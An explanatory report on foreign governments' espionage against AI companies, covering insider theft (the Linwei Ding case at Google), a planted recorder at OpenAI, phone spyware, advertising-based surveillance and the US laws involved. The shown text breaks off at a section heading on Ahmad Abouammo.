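# Spying on AI companies by foreign governments, through insiders and consumer devices

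## What counts as spying on an AI company, and what is there to take?

In October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and the charge does not allege spying, but the arrest drew public attention to specialists' concerns about whether foreign governments collect AI companies' secrets and how anyone would know.

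A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. They spend enormous sums on training and have hired thousands of people in a short time, and governments expect the systems to matter for economies and armies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned their staff that outsiders, some working for states, may seek information, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

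### What an AI company holds

A finished model is a large file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief can use and adjust stolen weights at once, without doing any research. This suits a state or criminal group that has the computers to run a strong model but could not train one, and wants it without the developer's restrictions. But stolen weights become outdated, because developers release better models every few months.

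Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, such as how to lay out the network, clean the data, improve a model after its main training run, or serve answers at lower cost. They reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A laboratory with better techniques can therefore match one that has many more chips.

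That makes insights most attractive to a country with its own laboratories and engineers but limited access to chips, such as China under American export restrictions. A state without engineers could do little with a training recipe except sell it. An insight also carries over from one model to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who learned the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Some of the best insights are also short. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an overheard phone call could have given away the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

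Training data and code are bulkier. Good data is expensive to collect and sort, and code turns an idea into something that runs, so both appeal to a competitor trying to catch up. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chip design still needs the means to build the chip, while a thief can quickly put AI code to new uses (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024).

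A foreign government can use stolen information about an AI company's business plans and dealings with governments without needing engineers. Meetings in the room where OpenAI found the recorder often covered product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). A government about to negotiate with an AI company over an investment or a data centre would gain from knowing what the company is prepared to accept. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times coverage, reports that prosecutors allege Alfozan looked for details of OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

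AI companies also hold their users' conversations, which may interest a security service more than any training recipe. In a precedent from social media, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had sold private information about critics of the kingdom.

### Espionage and its neighbours

State espionage is when a foreign government, or someone acting on its behalf, secretly collects information without the owner's permission. Espionage through people, which professionals call human intelligence, usually involves an insider and a handler. The insider has legitimate access to an organisation and misuses it for money, for a state or for private reasons. The handler is the intelligence officer or go-between who recruits the insider, sets tasks and receives the material. Many insiders have no handler, and a state that breaks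 into a company's network from abroad may not need an insider.

Other ways of losing a secret can look the same to the company as foreign spying, since the same files are taken. If they go to a rival firm, the theft is commercial. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. A leak to the press reaches everyone, including foreign governments, though none of them asked for it. An intelligence officer can also pose as a journalist, so that the leaker unknowingly gives secrets to a spy. Whistleblowers report suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the main US law on the subject, does not stop people from reporting suspected crimes to the responsible authorities.

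Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House has accused China of doing it on an industrial scale. But distillers collect answers from the company's own service, usually in violation of its terms of use, and don't need access to the company's files.

American officials accuse China most often, and the Chinese government denies the accusations. They also regularly name Russia and Iran. In 2023 the Justice Department and other agencies set up a strike force to combat the theft and illegal export of US technology to all three countries. The Gulf states are mentioned mainly because of the Twitter case, which involved Saudi Arabia.

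The United States spies too. The *National Security* chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors describes collecting information as part of the mission of the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. The American offence of economic espionage covers only theft that benefits a foreign government, so it would not cover someone who took a Chinese laboratory's secrets for the US government.

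### Three hard cases

A US court has more or less decided that copying an employer's files to found a start-up abroad is not economic espionage just because the government there subsidises such companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to hand secrets to officials. The evidence suggested only that he had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

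Under the definition above, this case is also theft rather than espionage, because there is no sign that anyone in government asked for the files. That is a little unsatisfying, since a state that pays well for a technology and never asks where it came from can end up with much of what a spy would have brought it.

Theft prompted by an official's hint is near the edge of the definition of spying. In the early 1990s a high-ranking Chinese official told the businessman Walter Liew that the government wanted a particular process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Liew then solicited employees of the chemical company DuPont to steal its version, according to Quimbee's case summary of *United States v. Liew*. A jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and in 2017 an appeals court affirmed the judgment in part. The official's stated wish was weaker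 than an order, but Liew knew which government wanted the process and set out to supply it.

In the last case, the thief sells to a company that a state partly owns. The Justice Department's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* quotes Congress as saying that a majority shareholding does not by itself make a company an arm of the state, and that a holding of only 10 per cent does not rule this out. The test is whether the government directs what the company does in practice, which outsiders will often be unable to tell.

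### Three roles for a consumer device

A consumer device is electronics anyone can buy, and it can serve a spy in three ways.

A spy can break into a target's device, such as an employee's phone, which has a microphone, a camera, messages and a record of its owner's movements. The employee may be loyal and never notice.

An insider can use their own device or account to take secrets out. Security staff use the term "exfiltration" for moving data out of an organisation without permission. It can be as simple as photographing a document or, as Ding did, uploading files to a personal cloud account.

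The third role is the planted device, which someone hides in a room or attaches to somebody else's equipment. The device at OpenAI was a thumb-sized hobbyist circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

These methods require different kinds of access. A spy can break into a phone from another continent, but copying files requires an account with permission to open them. Planting a recorder requires a few minutes alone in the right room, which a cleaner or a visitor might get. The recorder captures conversations that nobody wrote down, but someone could find it.

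### What US prosecutors must prove

Four federal offences cover most spying on AI companies. Two of them depend on the definition of a trade secret, which is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others do not know it.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Foreign government needed? | Trade secret needed? | Maximum prison term per count |
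|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or its agent | Yes | Yes | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (1832) | The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret tied to interstate or foreign commerce, meant someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer | No | Yes | 10 years |
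| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (951) | The defendant agreed to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, and acted without notifying the Attorney General | Yes | No | 10 years |
| Interception of conversations (2511) | The defendant intentionally intercepted a private conversation, or tried to, or used a device for the purpose | No | No | 5 years |

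Economic espionage depends on the defendant's state of mind. Ding argued before trial that the charge could not stand because no government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected the argument, finding no such requirement in the statute, as Courthouse News reported. Ding later won on the evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, takes a narrower view in its guidance to trial judges. Its *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* reserves the model jury instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". The two positions may differ little in practice, because contact with officials is the usual evidence that someone meant to benefit a state.

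A person can be convicted of attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret even if the information wasn't one, as long as they reasonably believed it was. Prosecutors can therefore bring cases based on sting operations. To prove a completed theft, prosecutors have to identify a particular piece of information and show that the defendant took it, and the law does not punish people for using general skill and experience in a new job. These rules work well for weights and code but poorly for algorithmic insights, because a researcher can memorize the best insights, which are also hard to separate from what any good researcher knows.

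The foreign-agent offence, section 951, does not have to involve a secret. The acts "need not involve espionage", according to Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, as quoted by emptywheel, a blog on national security law. The Attorney General has since told prosecutors to limit such charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown. A section 951 charge therefore now implies more than the statute requires.

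Interception is the simplest crime to prove. The law against it protects conversations whose speakers could reasonably expect privacy, which normally includes conversations in an office, according to the Justice Department's *1044. Definitions—"Oral Communication"*. It does not matter who the recording was for.

### Why the charge and the spying can come apart

Someone who really is spying for a foreign government may well face only one of the lesser charges. Prosecutors usually prove the state link with messages, payments or a documented relationship, and a competent handler avoids leaving any of these. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) describes how hard the link has been to prove in nearly three decades of prosecutions. Congress is considering changes to the law.

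Procedural rules also discourage espionage charges. Prosecutors need approval from the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division to file an economic espionage charge. If the best evidence is classified, they must coordinate with the agency that classified it before using it, and that agency may care more about protecting its source than about a conviction. The Justice Department's manual gives hacking or wire fraud on behalf of a foreign government as an example of a national security case that may include no espionage count.

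A lesser charge doesn't show whether a particular defendant is a spy, because people who are not spies face the same charges. Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer, was the first researcher to stand trial under a Trump-era crackdown on academics with ties to China. He was charged with fraud. A judge acquitted him, concluding that he had been caught out by confusing rules on declaring his work in China and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

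The OpenAI case is still unresolved on this point. In November 2026 prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, and a week later one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have confidential files on his computer for many reasons, and even an ordinary charge of trade-secret theft would require proof that he meant someone other than OpenAI to profit from them.

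## How can phones, televisions and other consumer devices collect for a state?

The OpenAI case has a defendant, but when a state listens through a phone it hacked from abroad, there is usually nobody to arrest. Investigators must infer what happened from crash logs and network traffic. They have become good at detecting spyware on a phone but are less good at identifying which government put it there. Only one prominent public claim involves people at AI companies, and experts disagree about whether an attack happened.

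### Phones

A phone constantly processes data from strangers, including messages, pictures, web pages and advertisements. If the software that opens this data has a flaw, an attacker can send something that makes the phone run the attacker's code. Phone makers expect this and isolate programs from one another, so the attacker normally needs several more flaws to get from the message app or browser to the core of the operating system. Specialists call this sequence an exploit chain. If it works without a tap or click from the owner, it is a zero-click attack.

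Governments that cannot build such a chain can buy one. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Apple says attacks with commercial spyware cost millions of dollars and often have a short shelf life.

The buyer of phone spyware gets nearly everything on the phone. One recent exploit chain installed spyware that copied iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data, call logs, saved passwords, location history, notes and calendars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Another program delivered through the same chain could record through the microphone. Encrypted messaging apps don't help, because the spyware reads messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them.

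Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity firm, is the clearest case of a technology company whose staff lost their phones' contents this way. In June 2023 Kaspersky (2023) announced that, while monitoring its office Wi-Fi, it had discovered a zero-click iMessage campaign against the iPhones of dozens of its employees. The oldest traces dated from 2019, according to company findings that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted on his blog (Schneier (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*). The attackers may therefore have had access to some phones for years before Kaspersky noticed, even though it specialises in finding such attacks. In October Kaspersky judged that the aim was probably covert surveillance.

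The attack used at least four previously unknown flaws and an undocumented weakness in Apple's chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023). Such an expensive attack suggests a state was behind it. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the US National Security Agency, but Kaspersky did not blame anyone. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that the FSB had political motives and gave no technical evidence.

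### The disputed iPhone crashes

iVerify, a company that sells phone security, made a similar claim about people closer to the AI industry. In June 2025 iVerify (2025) reported suspicious crashes on iPhones belonging to people affiliated with AI companies, political campaigns, media organisations and governments in the United States and the European Union. It did not name the AI companies.

iVerify analysed crash data from nearly 50,000 phones between April 2024 and January 2025. One kind of crash, in the program that handles iMessage, made up less than 0.001 per cent of the crash logs and appeared only on phones whose owners a state might want to spy on. The firm's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, attributes the crash to the feature that lets iPhone users share a nickname and photo with their contacts. If several nickname updates arrived in quick succession, one part of the program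 could change a piece of memory while another part was still reading it. Skilled attackers can sometimes use that sort of flaw to take control of a phone, and here they would have needed only the target's phone number or Apple ID.

iVerify believed that someone had targeted six phones. It saw clear traces of the flaw on four of them and clear signs of a successful break-in on two. On one phone, something changed and then emptied several folders of message data 20 seconds after the crash, which resembles the way spyware cleans up after itself. A senior EU official's phone crashed in this way about a month before Apple warned the official of a spyware attack.

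Apple rejected the claim. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, confirmed the bug but said that data from phones in use pointed to an ordinary software fault, which Apple had since fixed. He also said iVerify had not responded with meaningful technical evidence, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025).

Apple probably has the better data, since it can see far more iPhones than iVerify can, but it has not published that data and has a reputation to protect. iVerify, which has a product to sell, claims only "moderate confidence" and concedes that the emptied folders could have an innocent explanation. Its best argument is that the crashes turned up only among likely targets, but this would be more convincing if the company had defined likely targets beforehand. Its list includes officials, campaign staff, journalists and technology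 executives, the same kinds of people who install iVerify's product.

The suggested link to China has the same weakness. Every victim had been targeted by the Chinese state before, had business that mattered to the Chinese Communist Party, or had campaigned against it. Many people in politics and technology fit that description, and iVerify itself calls the evidence circumstantial. The outside experts it cites endorsed a broader conclusion, that attackers are breaking into phones in the United States, which is easier to accept than the account of these particular phones. Apple's warning to the EU official suggests that somebody attacked the official, but not that the attacker used this bug. For now, an attack on AI companies' staff is possible but not established.

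### Spyware cases from 2026

Traces on the phone itself give firmer findings. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies spyware, examined the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Its report *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes high-confidence signs that a zero-click attack through iMessage had installed Pegasus in December 2025 and January 2026. In such cases the product is much easier to identify than the customer, because Pegasus leaves similar traces whoever paid for it.

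The researchers received the activist's phone after a warning from Apple, which has sent such notices to users in more than 150 countries since 2021. Apple does not disclose what triggers a notice, so that attackers cannot adapt, and it does not name suspects. In late October 2026 it sent new notices to people in 99 countries, according to Smalley (2026), *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*. Members of the German parliament and government were among the recipients. Germany's cybersecurity agency told recipients to assume that attackers might have access to their phones, but nobody has publicly confirmed an infection in Germany, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries*. The attackers needed only phone numbers, and officials thought a state was almost certainly behind the operation, according to a Financial Times report relayed in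 Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert*. Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who checked several of the notices, said he had so far seen no signs of compromise in the logs that could confirm who was responsible.

The use of an expensive hacking tool is no longer proof that a state is behind an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one kit, with 23 pieces of attack code for iPhones, through three owners in a single year. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one location. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors anywhere. Google could not establish how the kit passed from one owner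 to the next. It did not work on phones with the latest software, and it shut itself off on phones in Lockdown Mode, a setting that disables features attackers often exploit.

### Apps whose maker a state can compel

Users hand their data to an app's maker, so the risk of spying depends on whether the government where the maker is based can get it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they learn of it secret, and it lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Chinese officials point out that the law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Critics answer that a Chinese company has no independent court in which to contest a request. Because the company would have to keep any request secret, outsiders should not expect to see one. The law is good evidence that the agencies could get the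 data, but not that they have asked for it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, so an engineer in Beijing who uses an American email service faces a similar risk.

The best proof that staff can reach such data comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In December 2022 it admitted that employees had obtained the internet addresses and other TikTok data of two journalists, one of them at the Financial Times, and of a few people connected to them. An internet address gives a rough location, and the employees wanted to know whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff who might be leaking to them. They did not find the leakers, and ByteDance fired four employees, two in China and two in the United States. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government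 was involved, but a state that could direct the company would have had access to the same data.

European regulators have taken action over possible state access to user data. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok 530 million euros, mainly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. TikTok said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data.

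DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with a popular chatbot, has faced restrictions for the same reason. Its privacy policy said that it stored users' data on servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan barred the app from government devices soon after. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary without their consent. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but gave no public evidence.

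An AI company has more reason to worry about chatbots than about video apps, because an engineer who pastes training code into a rival's chatbot for help gives the rival that code, whether or not a government ever asks for it.

### Location and advertising data

Spies can buy some of the information they want. When a web page or app has space for an advertisement, a computer auctions the space in less than a second and sends every bidder details of the device that will show it. These usually include an advertising ID, which stays with the device, and the device's internet address, which can reveal its rough location and the organisation whose network it is on, according to iTnews' *Australian gov, media networks reached by Israeli firm's spy ads*. Losing bidders receive these details too. Anyone who stores them can work out where a phone is at night and during working hours, which makes its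 owner easy to identify.

Governments buy phone location data from commercial brokers. In January 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had access to such data, and that it had allowed staff to search the American part five times in two and a half years. Foreign buyers would not find it hard to get data on Americans either. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2023 that American data brokers had sold them records on US military personnel, with names and home addresses, for as little as 12 cents a person, and had still sold to them when they used an Asian web domain. 404 Media also traced data from advertising auctions in ordinary mobile apps to surveillance firms and their government clients.

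In October 2026 researchers showed that the same auctions can also deliver an attack. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* describes Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. Its ads carried a small program that reported to the company's servers which device was showing them. For most devices nothing more happened, but the servers could send selected targets code that infected the device without a click. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera were infected this way with spyware from Candiru, an Israeli firm on a US blacklist. At least 45 devices there were infected in 2024 and 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026), which recounts Financial Times reporting.

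The advertising was on a much larger scale. Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid 3.77 billion times and won about 442 million auctions, iTnews reported. In a parallel investigation, the advertising security firm Confiant found that the company used each ad to build profiles linking devices to internet addresses and advertising IDs. A related group matched advertising identities to phone numbers, according to Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware*.

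The company may also have singled out users of Starlink, the satellite internet service. The security firm TrendAI found that one bidder bought 12.9 per cent of the ads shown to these users, against a baseline of 2.6 per cent. TrendAI did not name the bidder, but six sources told Reuters that it was Discover-Tech (Rijo, 2026, *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries*).

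ETV Bharat reports that Discover-Tech also aimed ads at staff of NATO, the European Commission, the chip designer Arm and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. It is unclear how closely this involves the AI industry, because Citizen Lab cautioned that an ad's appearance on an organisation's network does not by itself show that anyone there was a target. Confiant also found that ads linked to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total. At the least, a hostile party has probably profiled the devices involved. Google and several advertising companies have cut Discover-Tech off, and Citizen Lab recommends that governments make ad blocking mandatory and switch off advertising IDs.

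### Cameras, routers and televisions

A stranger can look through an internet-connected camera from anywhere if it still has its factory password. In May 2025 agencies from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland and seven other countries issued a joint advisory, *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*. The agencies reported that unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had tried to reach more than 10,000 cameras to follow aid on its way into Ukraine. Many were near border crossings, rail stations and military sites. About four in five were in Ukraine and a tenth in Romania. The agencies named the unit without hedging, which is about as strong as attribution gets outside a courtroom, but they did not say how many of the cameras the hackers got into.

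The spying produced pictures of trucks and trains. A camera in a laboratory's lobby would show who comes and goes, and one in a meeting room might show a whiteboard or pick up sound.

In February 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers that the same GRU unit controlled. Criminals had first infected the routers through default passwords that the owners had never changed, and the GRU then took over the network. It used the routers mainly to hide where its attacks came from and to steal login details from intelligence targets. A hijacked router also shows which services a household uses, though encryption hides most of the content. Owners rarely notice an infection, but in this case investigators found the malware and got a court's permission to delete it remotely.

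In March 2017 WikiLeaks published internal CIA documents on Weeping Angel, a tool that made certain Samsung televisions look switched off while their microphones kept recording. The documented version needed someone at the set with a USB stick, so it was closer to a planted device than to a remote break-in, though people often cite it as proof that a television can be taken over from a distance. The CIA has never confirmed the documents, but in 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking them, which leaves little doubt that they are genuine. They show that the agency had worked on the tool, but nobody has publicly identified a place where it was used.

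### Small boards and wearables

A hobbyist circuit board with a microphone, like the one at OpenAI, costs a few dollars. There is no public case yet of a state using one to spy on an AI company.

NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that hackers had entered the network of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory through an unauthorised Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. They took about 500 megabytes of data, including restricted files on a Mars mission, and went unnoticed for about ten months. Someone other than the hackers had connected the device, and the security staff did not know it was there. The inspector general described the attacker as sophisticated but did not name a country.

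Wearables mostly expose their owners through the apps they connect to. Le Monde showed in 2024 that bodyguards of Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had posted their runs publicly on the fitness app Strava, which revealed where the presidents were staying. Anyone could have looked without leaving a trace.

Camera glasses record what the wearer sees and hears. Meta's have a light that comes on during recording, but people nearby may not notice it or know what it means. The FBI said that the man who drove a truck into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans in 2025 had earlier filmed the streets with such glasses. There seems to be no public case of a state collecting intelligence through them, but an insider could use them to record a screen, as insiders already do with phones.

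### Everybody's data and one person's phone

In bulk collection, the collector gathers a little data about everyone, at almost no cost per person, and works out later who is interesting. In targeted collection, it already knows who it wants and spends heavily to learn a lot about that person. Appearing in a data broker's file is therefore little evidence that someone is being targeted, but a warning from Apple is a reason to get expert help.

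*Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports iVerify's latest annual findings, which include warnings Apple sent to the children of a bus driver in Ottawa and to a limousine driver in Australia. iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans of consumers' iPhones. Criminals seeking passwords and cryptocurrency accounted for three in four of the year's detections.

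As a very rough estimate, if states were behind a quarter of infections at that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have one or two staff phones infected by a state. That could easily be too high, because some of that quarter may not be the work of states and people who scan their phones may have more reason than most to worry. It could also easily be too low, because scans miss the spyware that hides best and an AI researcher is a more attractive target than the average iPhone owner. iVerify saw no Apple warnings on phones that two of the recent kits had infected, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a phone is clean.

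For an AI researcher, the phone matters most because it goes where the researcher goes, while a hijacked camera, television or planted circuit board stays in one place. Many algorithmic insights are short enough to say aloud, and a phone can pick them up in conversations at the office, at dinner and at home, often where company rules don't apply. Model weights are too large and too well separated from the phone to be stolen through it, although passwords saved on it could help a thief get into the network.

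Purchased data comes next, because it helps a state decide whose phone is worth paying to attack. A buyer can identify phones that are regularly in a laboratory's offices during the day and track them to their owners' homes. If the buyer can also match an advertising ID to a phone number, it may have all the information that some zero-click attacks require. The defences are simple and mostly free. Rocky Cole, iVerify's chief operating officer, told Axios that Lockdown Mode would probably have stopped the suspected attacks described in the company's 2025 report. Prompt updates would have blocked the kit that ended up with criminals.

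## How have insiders used personal devices and accounts to pass secrets to foreign governments?

Insiders already have a login and a badge from their employer, so the hard part is getting secrets out. In the best-documented American cases, they did this with a notes program, a cloud account, a messaging app or a phone camera.

Two of the five cases below come from Google, one from Twitter and two from the US government. Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter worked for a Saudi official, the sailor Jinchao Wei for a Chinese intelligence officer, and the State Department employee Michael Schena for people he believed to be Chinese agents. Nobody has proved that the files taken from Google reached a government, but they are the closest to what AI companies want to protect, and a spy could have taken them in the same way.

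### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that makes thousands of chips in a data centre act as one supercomputer, the kind needed to train large AI models. The job let him read internal documents on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, and on the systems it builds around GPUs bought from Nvidia.

No one has shown that an intelligence officer recruited Ding. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a job recruiter in China on WeChat, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that followed his trial. The recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience with GPUs, and another worried that his skills were too specific to Google. In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that worked on data privacy.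 Ding and the chairman spoke in May, and Ding began copying files that month. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

That August the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. His answer roughly matches American trade secret law, but he still worked at Google and was already taking the documents.

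A Google engineer copied text and screenshots from the company's internal site into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account. He moved 129 files on the first day, 21 May 2022, and nearly 600 by the end of July, and continued uploading until 2 May 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages and argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

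Copying the files' text into the notes program hid it from Google's monitoring software. A member of Google's security team testified that the software relied on details such as a document's author and the folder it came from, and pasting the text into a note removed them. The software also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Taking notes was normal for an engineer, and Ding had done it since his first day, on subjects ranging from chip design to a self-help book.

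He spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings with investors on Rongshu's behalf. In April 2023 he left Rongshu, and by the end of May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that he named a Google vice-president as a reference to a Chinese start-up programme, supplied a fake email address that he controlled, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the programme was due to phone. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme accepted him. In November he told investors from a stage in Beijing that Zhisuan would replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

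Prosecutors did not show that anyone paid Ding for the files. He wanted a senior job, shares and investment, and may have kept the files to help him answer technical questions he could not otherwise answer. One investor had already turned Rongshu down because its pitch lacked technical detail.

Google missed a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files from China to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the security team suspected that he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. On a video call on 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work and that he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case without finding the files he had uploaded earlier.

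While Ding was away, an intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days to make him appear to be in the office. According to the indictment, Google's systems should send security staff an "Impossible Location Signal" when someone logs in from one place and badges in at another, but The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe in for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office.

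An outsider whose identity is not public then told Google about the presentation in Beijing. The company cut off Ding's access within an hour, searched his activity logs and found a year of uploads. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The morning after he lost access, he went to the office and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

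At the trial two years later, Ding's lawyers said that he had taken the notes for his own career and had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. They also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The government's experts replied that the documents would let a builder skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both could be right, because notes can save years of work without containing enough detail to rebuild the system. The jury deliberated for about three hours and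 found Ding guilty of all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

To convict Ding on the espionage counts, the jury also had to find that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports how Judge Chhabria explained this requirement before the trial. The benefit did not have to be economic, and Ding could be guilty without having disclosed anything, but intending to benefit himself or China as a country was not enough. Prosecutors pointed to presentations in which he cited Chinese AI policy, and to his application for a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, where he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He had also courted state-owned companies, one of which, by his own account, was ready to invest 10 million yuan alongside the founder of the start-up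 programme.

Almost all of this evidence came from the autumn of 2023, and the uploads had ended that spring. Chhabria therefore concluded that no reasonable jury could find that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files. Ding did download them to his own computer in December 2023, when he was seeking state customers, but prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was a theft. One of Ding's lawyers said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences. The acquittal is narrower than the headlines suggest, because Chhabria found only that Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state came too late for the crime on which prosecutors had built their case.

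The theft convictions stood. In the August ruling, Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at sentencing twelve days later, he described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement. Chhabria imposed a year minus one day, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000. The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought understated how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The range was probably low because the federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to prove when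 nobody has used the files.

Ding is appealing his conviction. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October 2026. The government can impose sanctions without a conviction.

### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

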